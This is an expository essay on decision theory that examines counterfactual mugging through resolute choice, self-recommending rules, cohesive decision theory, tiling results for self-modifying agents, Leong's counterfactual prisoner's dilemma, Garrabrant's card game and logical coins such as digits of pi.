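Edward McClennen (1990) and other defenders of resolute choice mostly wanted to defend preferences that violate an axiom of expected utility theory. Agents with such preferences may later not want to carry out their plans. An agent that maximises expected utility and conditions on its evidence doesn't usually have this problem, but it does here, because Omega makes the payoff on one side of the coin depend on what the agent would do on the other. Unlike Ulysses, the agent keeps the same desires throughout and only learns how the coin landed.

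The closest case in this literature is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle of 1983. A billionaire will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. It would make you ill for a day. By the afternoon, you either have the money or you don't, and drinking won't change that. If you foresee that you will have no reason to drink, it is hard to form the intention. David Gauthier and McClennen hold that you should drink if you did well to adopt the plan. In their view, rationality means following the way of deliberating that serves you best, even when a different act would serve you better. Many philosophers cannot accept that conclusion.

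Gauthier and McClennen's view would support paying Omega if the agent heard of the deal in advance and resolved to pay. It gives less support for paying in Nesov's version, where the agent first hears of the deal after tails and so has no plan to stick to. The payer is also worse off than the drinker in the toxin puzzle, who at least has the million.

A more basic objection to resolute choice, raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia, is that it is unclear what it could mean to choose against one's own preferences for the sake of an earlier plan. If the agent cares about keeping to its plans, that concern belongs in the description of the outcomes. An agent that would give up more than $100 to avoid breaking a resolution will pay on tails even if it follows CDT, but its stakes are no longer those of the original problem. Alternatively, the agent may not be free to choose after tails, in which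 case resoluteness is a form of binding. Sylvester Kollin notes a similar ambiguity in McClennen's book, where resoluteness sometimes seems to be a power to make internal commitments and sometimes a sensitivity to earlier choices. An agent could have one without the other. Gauthier (1997) and Lara Buchak (2013), among others, have offered further interpretations.

Kollin also pointed out that an agent can refuse to pay and still be dynamically consistent. This corrects a common complaint that CDT and EDT are dynamically unstable because their followers want to commit to paying and then don't pay. An agent is dynamically inconsistent if it makes a plan and later fails to carry it out. The naive agent does this, but the sophisticated agent never planned to pay without a contract, so when it refuses, it does what it expected to do.

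Dai replied with a different test, which is whether an agent that could rewrite itself to use any decision theory would keep the one it has. The sophisticated agent would not, because before hearing how the coin landed it would turn itself into an agent that pays. Kollin agreed that sophisticated choice may undermine itself in this way, though he thought the answer might depend on how one interprets the theory. He also asked why needing commitments should count as a fault. Defining instability to include that need assumes the point at issue.

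### Theories that recommend themselves

Dai's test has a history in philosophy. Brian Skyrms observed in 1982 that choosing a decision rule is itself a decision, so one can use a rule to decide whether to adopt it. A rule is self-recommending if, by its own standard, its followers' behaviour is at least as good as any alternative.

No sensible rule passes this test in every situation. Meacham sets aside agents who expect to forget something, such as how a coin landed, agents who expect their values to change, and agents who expect to stray from the rule, because failure in these cases doesn't count against the rule. An example of the last kind is an alcoholic who would enjoy an evening at the bar if she could stay sober but knows that she won't. Even with these agents excluded, Meacham finds that EDT fails in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem and CDT fails in the case of Satan's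 apple.

He doesn't discuss counterfactual mugging, but it fits his test well. The agent forgets nothing, keeps the same values, and follows its decision rule exactly. Still, before the toss, an EDT agent expects $4,950 from paying on tails and $0 from refusing, which is what it will do. The same is true of a CDT agent if Omega hasn't yet made its prediction.

Pettigrew (2023) argues in *On choosing how to choose* that failing the test rules a theory out. Suppose a theory is correct about which options are rationally permissible, and one of its verdicts is that using it is impermissible. He says it could never be impermissible to use a theory that gets every such verdict right, so the theory cannot be correct after all. He doesn't think passing the test is enough, because a theory that permits everything also permits its own use.

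Pettigrew proves that Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory always passes. He imagines an agent that doesn't know which decision problem it will face. In each possible problem, the theory picks an option with the highest expected utility, so no other theory can do better when the agent averages over all of them. Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek keep this result in *Choosing How to Choose* (2025), and also find that theories which allow for attitudes to risk undermine themselves under some kinds of uncertainty about which problem the agent will face.

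The proof assumes that the state of the world doesn't depend on which option the agent chooses, and Pettigrew leaves CDT and EDT for later work. The proof also evaluates a theory only by the payoff from the option it recommends in the problem the agent actually faces. This excludes Omega's prize, so the result doesn't cover the mugging.

His argument that a correct theory can't forbid its own use is also less secure here. If paying can be an irrational act that comes from a good disposition, as MacAskill's Global CDT allows before the toss, then a theory might be right about every act and still leave an agent worse off for being known to follow it.

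The result of the test also depends on when the agent applies it. Before the toss, a CDT agent would like to become a payer. After tails, it values being a payer in this deal at −$100 and is content with its rule. An updateless agent is content with its rule at both times. The test supports Premise 4 only if the result before the toss takes priority over the result after it, which someone who refuses to pay denies.

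### Acting on the plan that was best at the start

Meacham's proposal, cohesive decision theory, builds premise 4 into the decision rule. The agent performs the act that it would have wanted to bind itself to, whether or not it ever could have. Each complete strategy s gets a score

CoEU(s) = Σ ic(w : s) × iu(w),

where ic(w : s) is the agent's initial probability for world w on the supposition that it follows s, and iu(w) is the utility it initially gave to w. The evidential form of the theory treats s as evidence about w, and the causal form asks what s would bring about. If the agent at first gave heads a probability of one half, the evidential form scores paying on tails at $4,950. The causal form agrees if Omega's prediction counts as an effect of the agent's strategy. The theory is therefore close to UDT, though Meacham does not describe the agent as a computation that may run in many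 places.

Such an agent need not have made a plan, so the theory, unlike resoluteness, applies to Nesov's agent. As in UDT, what the agent learns still determines which part of its strategy it follows.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes a variant of the mugging in which whether an agent that chooses by its prior should act on new evidence depends on whether Omega's reasoning uses the same evidence. The coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and Omega first shows the agent some practice tosses. If, on heads, Omega considers what the agent would have done after those same practice tosses, the best policy with Nesov's sums is to estimate the bias from them and pay unless the chance of tails is above 10,000/10,100, or about 99%. It would take 100 practice tosses, all tails, to make the agent refuse. If Omega's chance of giving the prize is instead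 the overall probability that the agent would pay, averaged over every set of practice tosses it might have seen, the best policy is to pay whatever the practice tosses show.

An agent may no longer know what its initial beliefs were. Meacham offers a second version of the theory for such cases, which uses the agent's current utilities and averages over the initial beliefs it might have had. If the agent is 80% sure that it began with a probability of one half for heads, and 20% sure that it began certain of tails, paying is worth 0.8 × $4,950 − 0.2 × $100 = $3,940.

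It is harder to say which beliefs should count as initial. Meacham thinks it would be arbitrary to use the first ones the agent ever had. He prefers the probabilities the agent should have if it had no evidence, and also mentions those of an ideal subject in the agent's position. These priors differ and could lead to different policies.

Meacham answers the complaint that people should act on what they believe now by saying that it begs the question if "reasonable" already means what standard decision theory prescribes. This keeps the complaint from refuting his theory, but it doesn't give a person who has seen tails a reason to adopt it. He defends the theory by arguing that its advice is plausible overall, though he admits that some of it is odd. The evidential version implies that an agent should take only one of two transparent boxes. The theory also implies that an alcoholic should go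 to the bar, because the best strategy at the start is to go and not drink.

The "commitment theory" of July 2026, mentioned in the discussion of MacAskill's Global CDT, tries to have the agent pay without calling paying rational. It treats paying as loyalty to one's past self, a consideration separate from decision theory. The agent makes one general commitment, as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to, so it doesn't need to foresee particular deals. The proposal compares this to telling yourself to get up early, which can make you do it even though you don't want to in the morning.

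An agent that has made this commitment is bound when Omega turns up, even if it first hears of the deal after the coin lands tails, so it can pay without relying on premise 4. An agent that hasn't made it is in the same position as before. A CDT agent would have no reason to let the commitment cover predictions that Omega had already made. According to the proposal, this hardly matters for people, because nobody has been predicting them closely enough. The content of the commitment is less settled than the word "loyalty" suggests, since what it would have been good to commit to depends on which past beliefs one consults.

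### When an agent keeps its own rule

Kollin distinguishes three questions that are easy to confuse in arguments about binding: which choice is rational, which decision rule one should build into an agent, and which rule agents will in fact use. Someone can think CDT is right about which acts are rational and still advise against building an agent that follows it. If the builder expects Omega to examine the finished agent before the toss, the expected gain of $4,950 is a good reason to build one that pays. What agents will do depends partly on whether they get to rewrite themselves in time. Answering the last two questions does not settle what it would be rational for an unbound agent to do after seeing tails.

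Demski and colleagues study which rules an agent would leave in place if it could change them. Their motive is AI safety, since giving a system good properties is no use if it will want to remove them. They say a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties is not motivated to change them. Because a theory that recommends switching to another theory is in some sense inconsistent, they also regard tiling as a condition of rationality, though a strict one.

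In their model, some actions are self-modifications, which force the agent to respond in a set way to some later observation. Each has a counterpart action that looks the same from outside but changes nothing, such as a robot's pretending to use a soldering iron on its own circuits. They assume that two policies that lead to the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility, a condition they call Policy Fairness. Without an assumption like this, agents could receive lower utility simply for keeping their rule.

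Their first theorem is that, under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1, the version that chooses a whole policy at once, never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself. This is because any such policy has a counterpart with the same outward behaviour and no modification, and the two are equally good. In the mugging, "rewrite yourself, then pay on tails" and "pretend to rewrite yourself, then pay on tails" are both worth $4,950. A sophisticated CDT agent prefers the real rewrite because it knows that if it only pretends, it will refuse to pay on tails.

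Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a later self. Real agents have to think further when a situation arises, so they can't know beforehand exactly what they will decide. Demski and colleagues therefore turn to UDT 1.0, Dai's original version, which picks one response at a time.

That version can get stuck when its responses need to match, as it did with the choice of $10 or $20 in an earlier example, and an agent that foresaw this would have a reason to rewrite itself. The second theorem rules out such cases by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its acts also looks at least as good when the agent considers it separately. Given this assumption and Policy Fairness, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues call the new assumption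 bold and unjustifiable because it comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

The third theorem replaces it with five narrower assumptions:

- A self-modification changes the response to exactly one other observation and can't force further modifications.
- It is worth the same as its harmless double together with the changed response.
- The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it need not know which acts the rule will pick.
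- It is certain that the response which looks best singly is also the one that belongs to the best pair of responses.
- It expects "whatever turns out to be best" to be worth at least as much as the best act it could name.

The proof compares modifying the rule with leaving it alone. The second assumption implies that modifying is worth no more than the best pair of acts, one now and one later. The last implies that the agent loses nothing by replacing the specific later act in that pair with "whatever belongs to the best pair". The fourth lets the agent replace that in turn with "whatever looks best at the time", and the third implies that the agent knows it will do this anyway. So some act that involves no modification is at least as good as modifying.

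These assumptions are demanding. Suppose a UDT 1.0 agent is only 90% sure it will pay after tails, and Omega's prediction is always correct. Leaving itself alone is worth 0.9 × $4,950 = $4,455, so the agent would rather rewrite itself to guarantee that it pays. Demski and colleagues compare the last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. That assumption nearly requires the foresight they wanted to do without. The agent must also have probabilities about its own probabilities, which are hard to define without contradiction, and the limit on self-modification is severe.

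Demski and colleagues describe the theorems as mathematical sketches, and all three assume that the agent's prior is good enough to choose a policy by. An agent that is still working out mathematical facts may start with nearly arbitrary beliefs about them, so the policy it would have committed to at the start may be poor. For such agents, the researchers do not yet have a theorem, only conjectures about what one would need.

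## Two variants: a symmetric mugging and a card game

An agent that pays in the original case is $100 poorer than if it had refused, and anyone who argues for paying has to explain why that shouldn't matter. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, an agent that always pays ends up richer than one that always refuses, however the coin lands. Chris Leong posted the case in December 2019, and Vladimir Slepnev, who writes on LessWrong as cousin_it, described much the same case in a comment. Leong's later revision, *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, credits both with finding it independently.

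Omega tosses a coin and tells the agent how it landed, but now it asks for $100 either way. It also pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. There are four policies:

| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
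| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Here the two players are the agent that sees heads and the agent that sees tails. Each saves $100 by refusing, and each one's prize depends on the other's willingness to pay. The case amounts to two counterfactual muggings at once. Under the prior, paying on tails has an expected gain of $4,950, as in the original, and paying on heads adds another $4,950.

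Leong aimed the case at people who refuse to pay because the coin has landed tails and heads no longer matters. If they reason the same way when it lands heads, they get nothing in either case. Slepnev couldn't think of a reverse case, in which an agent that ignores other branches is certain to get more. There can't be one as long as the payoffs depend only on the agent's policy. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an updateless agent can adopt any policy that an updateful agent follows. If one of those policies did better in every branch, the updateless agent would therefore choose it.

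Abram Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes "all-upside" from "mixed-upside" cases. In all-upside cases, such as Leong's, the agent gains from being updateless in the situation it is in. In mixed-upside cases, such as the original mugging, the gain goes to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes in. All-upside choices don't depend on the exact prior. If h is the prior probability of heads, always paying in Leong's case is worth $9,900 for every h, while paying in the original case loses money on average when h is below about 1%. Demski adds that a decision theory can handle all-upside cases without handling mixed-upside ones. Someone can therefore pay in Leong's case and refuse in the original without contradiction, and Leong has agreed that paying in his case doesn't commit anyone to paying in the original.

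### Paying because the two choices are alike

One of Leong's readers objected that an agent can pay in his case without caring about the other branch. Suppose the coin has landed tails and the agent fully accepts this. Whether it receives $10,000 depends on what Omega predicted it would do on heads. If the agent expects to reason in much the same way on heads as on tails, paying on tails is evidence that it would have paid on heads.

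Let a be the probability that the agent would have paid on heads if it pays now, and b the probability that it would have paid on heads if it refuses now. Paying is worth $10,000a − $100 and refusing is worth $10,000b, so the agent should pay if a is more than one percentage point higher than b. An EDT agent will pay if it sees even a slight correlation between its two choices. It conditions on tails throughout and receives the money in the world where the coin landed tails. A CDT agent refuses, because paying can't change a prediction Omega has already made.

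Leong first answered that the two choices need not match because they respond to different observations. He also thought that an agent comparing its options should set aside what it knows about how it decides, since perfect knowledge of its own rule would leave it only one option to consider. His critic compared the two sides of the coin to identical twins playing a prisoner's dilemma from two rooms, one with green walls and one with blue. The twins see different colours, but this does not affect what they choose. Leong came to accept the objection and suggested raising the price on one side to $200 as a repair. If Omega asked for $200 on tails, an agent that would pay $100 on heads would not automatically pay on tails, so he suspected that it would have to consider whole policies.

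The difference between $100 and $200 is too small for this. An EDT agent that sees the $200 side needs a to exceed b by two percentage points, compared with one on the $100 side. Unless it thinks its two choices are almost unrelated, it pays on both sides and ends up with $9,800 on the $200 side and $9,900 on the $100 side.

A much higher price on tails does separate the two kinds of agent. If Omega asks for $9,000 on tails and $100 on heads, an EDT agent that sees tails will refuse unless a exceeds b by more than 90 percentage points. If it knows it would refuse on tails, it has no reason to pay on heads either, so it gets nothing. An updateless agent pays on both sides and ends up with $1,000 or $9,900. So Leong's repair can work, but only if the prices are far apart and the correlation is imperfect.

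His later revision moves the stakes in the other direction. Omega tosses the coin, predicts what the agent would have chosen if it had landed the other way, and seals the prediction in an envelope. It then explains all this and asks for $1. If the envelope contains a prediction of refusal, Omega does $1 million of damage to the agent. Agents that always pay lose $1, and agents that always refuse lose $1 million. This makes refusing look more foolish, but it also strengthens the objection from correlation, because an EDT agent now pays if a exceeds b by more than one in a million.

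One commenter on *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* said he would refuse because any punishment would depend on a self that doesn't exist. Another replied that the prediction is a fact about the actual world, even though it concerns a situation that never happened. The reply is correct, and it shows how this case differs from the original counterfactual mugging. In the original, once an agent has seen tails, nothing it would have done on heads affects what it gets.

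Leong concluded that we should evaluate policies rather than individual acts. But evaluating policies isn't enough to make an agent pay, even in his case. After tails, an agent that ranks the four policies by their results on tails will choose "pay only on heads", which gives $10,000, so it refuses to pay. After heads, it would choose "pay only on tails" and also refuse. Omega foresees both refusals and pays nothing. The agent also has to stop conditioning on the coin, which is why MacDermott and colleagues prefer the name "updatelessness" to "policy selection".

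We can test how far the symmetric case supports paying in the original mugging by setting the price back to $100 on both sides and gradually shrinking the tails prize. As long as that prize is above $100, an agent that always pays does better on both sides than one that never pays. When the prize is $50, the agent that always pays ends up $50 worse off on tails. When it is zero, paying on heads earns nothing, and the case is the original mugging. For an updateless agent, paying on tails is worth $4,950 in expectation whatever the size of the tails prize, because that payment earns the prize on heads. But someone who cares only about the actual branch no longer has a reason to pay on tails once the prize there falls to $100.

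### Keeping a low card secret

Scott Garrabrant's card game removes Omega but keeps the loss in the actual branch. In Demski and Garrabrant's description, Alice receives a random card, either high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is high.

Under these penalties, Bob does best by reporting his true belief. If he believes that the card is high with probability q, his expected loss is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p = q. Alice wants p to be as low as possible. She will play only once. Bob is in the next room and can't see her face, but he is good at working out how she thinks. Alice sees that her card is low.

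If Alice shows a low card, Bob states a probability of zero and she loses nothing. But if her policy is to show low cards, Bob will infer that any card she hides is high, and a high card will cost her $1. High and low are equally likely, so this policy loses 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob has no evidence and states one half, so she loses 25 cents with either card. Always showing the card loses 50 cents on average. Showing only high cards loses the same amount, because Bob then infers that a hidden card is low.

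Showing low cards only some of the time doesn't help either. If Alice shows them with probability s, Bob believes that a hidden card is high with probability 1/(2 − s), and her average loss is 1/(2(2 − s)) dollars. This rises from 25 cents when s is zero to 50 cents when s is one. As long as Bob knows Alice's policy, his stated probability averages one half over the two cards, whatever the policy is. Her average loss is therefore 1/4 plus the variance of his stated probability, so it is lowest when he states the same probability for both cards. This result depends on the squared penalty. If Alice lost p dollars instead of p², she would lose 50 cents on average under every policy, so hiding her card wouldn't help.

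The low card corresponds to tails in the mugging. Hiding it costs Alice 25 cents, and being someone who would hide it saves her 75 cents when the card is high. By the prior, this policy gains

0.5 × 75¢ − 0.5 × 25¢ = 25¢

compared with showing low cards. When Alice has a high card, what Bob infers from her silence depends on what she would have done with a low one, just as Omega's prize on heads depends on what the agent would have done on tails. To see any reason for hiding her low card, Alice has to consider an observation counterfactual, namely how things would have gone if she had seen a high card. Demski and Garrabrant call the game equivalent to counterfactual mugging.

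Unlike in Leong's case, relying on correlation does not help an agent here. An EDT agent holding a low card shows it and loses nothing, and no evidence about its other choices could improve on that. A CDT agent does the same.

The game helps answer readers who suspect Omega of a trick or doubt that anyone could predict them so well, because Bob only draws conclusions from silence, as card players do all the time. But he still has to judge what kind of player Alice is, and more reliably than Omega had to. Suppose he has probability a of judging correctly whether she hides low cards, and acts as if he were certain. If Alice always hides her card, she loses 1 − 0.75a dollars on average. If she shows low cards, she loses 0.125 + 0.375a. Hiding is better only when a is above 7/9, or about 78%, whereas the threshold for Omega was 50.5%. The threshold is higher here because a player who always hides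 loses $1 with either card if Bob mistakes her for someone who shows low ones.

If Bob lacked such insight, economists would expect Alice to show the card. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, explain the standard theory of how firms disclose facts that customers can verify. The firms with the best products reveal their quality, so customers think less of those that stay silent. The best of the silent firms then gain by revealing theirs, and this continues until silence is a sign of the worst quality.

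They tested the theory in a laboratory with 324 people. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and either revealed it or stayed silent, and a receiver then guessed it. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was closer to the truth. About 95% of senders with a 4 or 5 revealed it. Most senders with a 2 hid it, and this paid off because receivers guessed too high when the sender stayed silent. Play eventually matched the theory among participants who switched roles at random and learned the true number after each round. Senders with high numbers thus mostly acted as an updateful Alice would, but they had no way to convince receivers beforehand that they would hide high numbers too. Demski and Garrabrant's Alice would want to commit herself visibly before the game.

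People keep harmless secrets to protect damaging ones. A government agency may "neither confirm nor deny" that it holds certain records even when it holds none, because if it denied having records whenever it had none, refusing to answer would reveal that it had some. But unlike Alice, who won't play again, the agency expects more requests, so it has an ordinary reason to keep to its policy.

### Sailing into a storm

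Poker players also make moves that look bad for the hand they hold, and Alice's silence can look like another example. *Counterintuitive Counterfactual Strategies* (2014) analyzes a small game of this kind. An attacker gives up 11 points to learn whether the sea will be stormy or calm, which are equally likely, and then attacks by land or by sea. The defender sees the route but not the weather, and either fights or runs. If the defender runs, the attacker takes the city and gains 20 points. If the defender fights, a land attack gains nothing, while a sea attack gains 30 points in calm weather and loses 10 in a storm. The attacker loses another 10 points for sailing through a storm.

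An attacker who sails only in calm weather reveals the weather to the defender, who then fights land attacks and runs from sea attacks. The attacker loses one point on average. The best policy is to sail whenever the sea is calm and one time in three when it is stormy, which guarantees an average gain of at least two thirds of a point. Yet in a storm, against a defender who always fights, sailing leaves the attacker 20 points worse off than going by land. The post describes this as a doomed attack made for the sake of calm weather that didn't occur.

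That description depends on which defender the attacker faces. Against the attacker's best policy, a defender who runs from two thirds of sea attacks does just as well as one who always fights. If an attacker who has seen the storm faces the first defender, he loses 11 points on average by either route, so he is no worse off sailing. An updateful attacker could therefore follow the best policy against that defender without regret. By contrast, hiding her low card costs Alice 25 cents against a Bob who understands her, and it can never do better than showing the card.

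Both games nevertheless show that one branch can depend on another without an imaginary predictor. This happens whenever an opponent has to guess what a player knows from what she does. A player who chooses the best act for each card separately can then do worse on average than one who chooses a policy. But once Alice has seen a low card, she may think that a high card she was never going to see gives her no reason to lose 25 cents. If so, nothing else in the game gives her one, and she is in the same position as the agent in the original case after tails.

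## When the coin is a digit of pi

In September 2009, Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaced the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. Omega says it has just computed the digit, which is 8, and asks for $100 because 8 is even (the asked branch). If the digit had been odd (the rewarded branch), Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, provided it expected the agent to pay if the digit was even. A mathematical fact used in this way is called a logical coin.

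An agent that hasn't done the calculation has no reason to favour either parity, so under its prior, paying is worth $4,950 on average, as with an ordinary coin. For other mathematical facts, the prior may not be even. Suppose Omega uses the first digit of 2 to the power of 65,536, asks for $10 if it is even, and pays $9 if it is odd. The first digits of powers of 2 tend to follow Benford's law, which makes small digits more common and gives an even digit a probability of only 39.1%. With this prior, paying gains an average of 0.609 × $9 − 0.391 × $10, or about $1.57, whereas at even odds it would lose 50 cents.

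The two cases differ in the rewarded branch. We can describe, without contradiction, a whole world in which a coin that landed tails landed heads instead, but anyone who assumes that the 10,000th digit of pi is odd and keeps calculating will reach a contradiction.

Nesov thought the difference between a coin and a digit of pi mattered less than it seems. He wanted the case to destroy the intuition that a coin could have landed either way but a mathematical truth could not. His original coin was deterministic, so it couldn't have landed otherwise either. Even so, an agent with enough time can calculate the digit, but it can't work out how an unseen coin landed just by thinking.

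### Who picked the digit

One of Nesov's readers pointed out that Omega might have known the digit beforehand. A swindler using a coin has to lie about the toss, but Omega can always collect without lying by choosing a digit it has already looked up and knows is even. Paying such an Omega is worth −$100 under any sensible prior. Nesov replied that Omega isn't trying to win, and that its decision to run the game doesn't depend on what the digit is.

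The agent needs some reason to believe this. Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) suggests that the predictor could ask the agent for a random number before explaining the game, and use the digit at that position. But as Nesov noted, if the position is random, drawing it plays the part of an ordinary coin toss. "What if the digit had been odd?" then means "What if the draw had been 10,001 instead of 10,000?" The 10,001st digit is 5, so the agent could have won the prize without anything impossible happening.

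Omega doesn't need a random draw, as long as its reason for choosing the digit has nothing to do with the digit's value. In the comments on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a March 2012 post by Slepnev, one reader imagined an Omega that rewards you if the ten-billionth digit is 0, 2 or 5. Omega picked these numbers because people have ten fingers and because of where certain letters fall in the alphabet. Another reader answered that if he could verify this, he would assign the reward a probability of 0.3. To keep the case purely logical, we can suppose that nobody chose the digit and that the laws of the agent's world have always made Omega use the millionth one.

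### An agent that writes its successor

Slepnev's post contains the main argument for staying updateless about mathematics. He models precommitment as the writing of a successor:

1. An agent must write a program that will face the mugging with the millionth digit of pi. The agent can't calculate the digit, but the program will have all the computing power it needs. The agent receives whatever the program wins or loses.
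2. All that matters about the program is whether it pays when asked, so the agent has a single yes-or-no choice.
3. "Yes" wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The agent is therefore accepting or declining a bet on the digit.
4. An agent that gives the digit an even chance of being odd values this bet at $4,950 and accepts it.
5. So the agent writes a program that pays, even after the program has calculated that the digit is even.

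The digit may be as obvious to the program as 2 + 2 = 4. Slepnev found the conclusion startling because it implies that an AI should start with a "logical prior" over mathematical statements and follow it forever. Otherwise, the agent would refuse to pay but want its successor to pay. The same conflict appeared with an ordinary coin when the agent had the chance to sign a contract or rewrite itself.

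The argument depends on what the program's author didn't know, so it doesn't require the program to forget all mathematics. An author that already knows a digit is even won't bet that it's odd, so it has no reason to write a program that pays in a mugging over that digit. For the same reason, the program doesn't have to honour bargains about whether 1 + 1 = 2. But its behaviour also depends on when the author wrote it. If the author had first spent another hour calculating, it might have written a program that refuses to pay.

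Like the earlier argument from precommitment, this one is about what an agent would want to set up in advance. It leaves open why the program should still be guided by its author's ignorance once it has calculated the digit.

Nesov objected to step 2, saying that a program can use facts its author couldn't, so the author should write one that calculates the digit and acts on the result. Another reader replied that calculating the digit adds nothing, because Omega asks for money only if the digit is even, so a rule for what to do when asked is already a rule for even digits. This is true of the program Omega really asks, but it may not be true of the program in Omega's prediction, depending on how Omega predicts.

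### What exactly Omega predicts

If the digit is odd, Omega has to work out whether the agent would have paid if the digit had been even and the agent had checked it, in order to decide whether to award the prize. But an agent that correctly checks an odd digit finds that it is odd. A commenter called jacobt therefore argued that the mugging with a logical coin is not well defined. Slepnev accepted that Omega faces the same difficulty as the agent, because each has to reason about a world that is impossible given what it knows.

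Omega could be working out at least three different things:

- how the agent responds when someone tells it that the digit is even
- how the agent responds when its own calculation wrongly comes out even
- how the agent responds after calculating the digit correctly.

Dai considered the last of these in 2009, in the exchange that led to Nesov's post. He imagined an agent that can't calculate the digit now but will be able to later, and asked what it should want its future self to do. If the digit is even, the future self learns this, refuses to pay, and keeps the $100. If the digit is odd, the self that Omega simulates learns that and agrees to pay, so Omega awards the $10,000. This policy has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000, which is $50 more than always paying.

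The same policy works if Omega merely tells a simulated agent that the digit is even. An agent that checks and finds that the digit is odd knows it is inside a prediction, so it pays. If the digit is even, it refuses. Only an agent that can't or doesn't check has to choose between paying every time it hears "even" and refusing every time.

Nesov had the faulty calculation in mind. He pictured the agent as a program containing a procedure that calculates the digit. For the 10,001st digit, which is odd, Omega first performs "surgery" on the program, replacing the result of the calculation with "even", and then sees what the rest of the program does. A program that refuses to pay after calculating an even digit will refuse here too, and lose the prize.

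| What Omega works out | Always pay | Always refuse | Check, and refuse only if the digit comes out even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to being told "even" | $4,950 | $0 | $5,000 |
| Response to a calculation altered to give "even" | $4,950 | $0 | $0 |
| Response to a correct calculation | $4,950 | $0 | $5,000 |

Slepnev's step 2 therefore needs either the altered calculation or a successor that can't check the digit. If the author expects Omega to simulate a program that calculates correctly, it can choose separately what the program does when it finds an even digit and when it finds an odd one. The best program refuses if the digit is even and pays if it is odd. The author can then win $10,000 without risking $100, so it isn't betting on the digit.

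Under Nesov's reading, Dai suggested a simpler reason to pay. An agent that calculates that the digit is even should wonder whether that is true or whether Omega has altered its code to give that result. It can't tell, so it should act as if it doesn't know the digit. Such an agent never has to believe that a mathematical truth could have been different. Demski reports in *Naturalistic Logical Updates* (2016) that Garrabrant gave him a similar argument, in which the agent can't trust its own logic because a simulator may be spoofing it. Garrabrant added that the agent should choose a policy in advance rather than assign probabilities to being simulated. Like the simulation defence of paying in the original case, this works only if Omega runs an altered copy.

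The surgery is also hard to define. Nesov admitted that the digit's parity may not be located in any one place in the program, and proposed to find it by asking which parts of the program bear on the question. Dai doubted that this has an objective answer. We can establish what a program does when it receives the message "the digit is even" by running it on that message, but what it would do if 1 were even depends on how Omega chooses to rewrite it. Dai added that if the reward were high enough, an agent that knew Omega's code would rearrange its own code so that the surgery gave the right answer. He concluded that if such problems count, an agent would sometimes want to change its decision theory, whichever one it used.

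*Doubts about Updatelessness*, a later write-up of a discussion with Demski, uses this to argue that the problem is unfair. In its example, two agents face an odd digit, and both follow the rule of refusing to pay only if they believe the digit is even. The first calculates the digit by obscure methods that Omega's surgery misses, so even in the altered world it believes the digit is odd and pays. The second uses standard methods, which Omega alters, so it believes the digit is even and refuses. Omega rewards the first agent and not the second, although they differ only in how they calculate the digit. The post also concludes that there is no fact about what would follow from a false mathematical statement.

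A suggestion in the comments on Slepnev's post would avoid surgery. Anything can be proved from a false assumption, so when the digit is odd, one can prove both "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses". Omega could go by whichever proof is shorter. If the agent's program simply pays whenever Omega asks, a few lines prove that it pays, while any proof that it refuses would have to calculate the digit first and then use the contradiction. Slepnev welcomed this idea. Another reader objected that some digits might have very short calculations, and asked why an agent should lose the prize because it couldn't arrange an even shorter proof about itself. The reply was that such a digit can't serve as a coin, because the agent would have worked it out before committing itself. Comparing proof lengths gives Omega a definite rule for digits that are hard to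 calculate, but other rules are possible and might reward different agents.

### Paperclips and staples

Dai thought that another version could avoid the trouble over Omega's prediction. In *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (March 2012), the agent is a paperclip maximiser, which cares about nothing except how many paperclips there are. Omega tells it that the millionth digit of pi is odd, and the agent's own calculation agrees. Omega has therefore given it control of a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. Had the digit been even, Omega would have given control to a staple maximiser, in a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. (In this case, the odd digit is the one that leaves the agent with something to give up.)

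The staple maximiser then asks for control. It argues that before either of them knew the digit, both would have agreed to hand over the universe to the other. Under the prior, keeping control yields an expected 0.5 × 10¹⁰ paperclips and the exchange yields 0.5 × 10²⁰, ten billion times as many. The staple maximiser would gain by the same factor. But the paperclip maximiser has already calculated the digit, so it knows that it will get 10¹⁰ paperclips if it keeps control and none if it hands it over.

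Nesov argued for keeping the universe. In his view, an agent can cooperate with a counterpart in another branch through a decision that both can reach from the knowledge they share. That knowledge doesn't include the result of a coin toss, because each sees a different result. But a digit of pi is the same for everyone who calculates it, so both maximisers can use it, and the strategy they reach together favours the only world that can exist. The winner then keeps the whole universe, because the loser has nothing to offer.

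He connected this with a difference between observing and calculating. By observing, an updateless agent learns only where it is among the worlds it considers possible, whereas by calculating it can learn that one of those worlds was never possible, so there is nothing in that world to cooperate with. The difference is real, but it doesn't explain why the agent should base its plans on the revised set of worlds rather than the original one.

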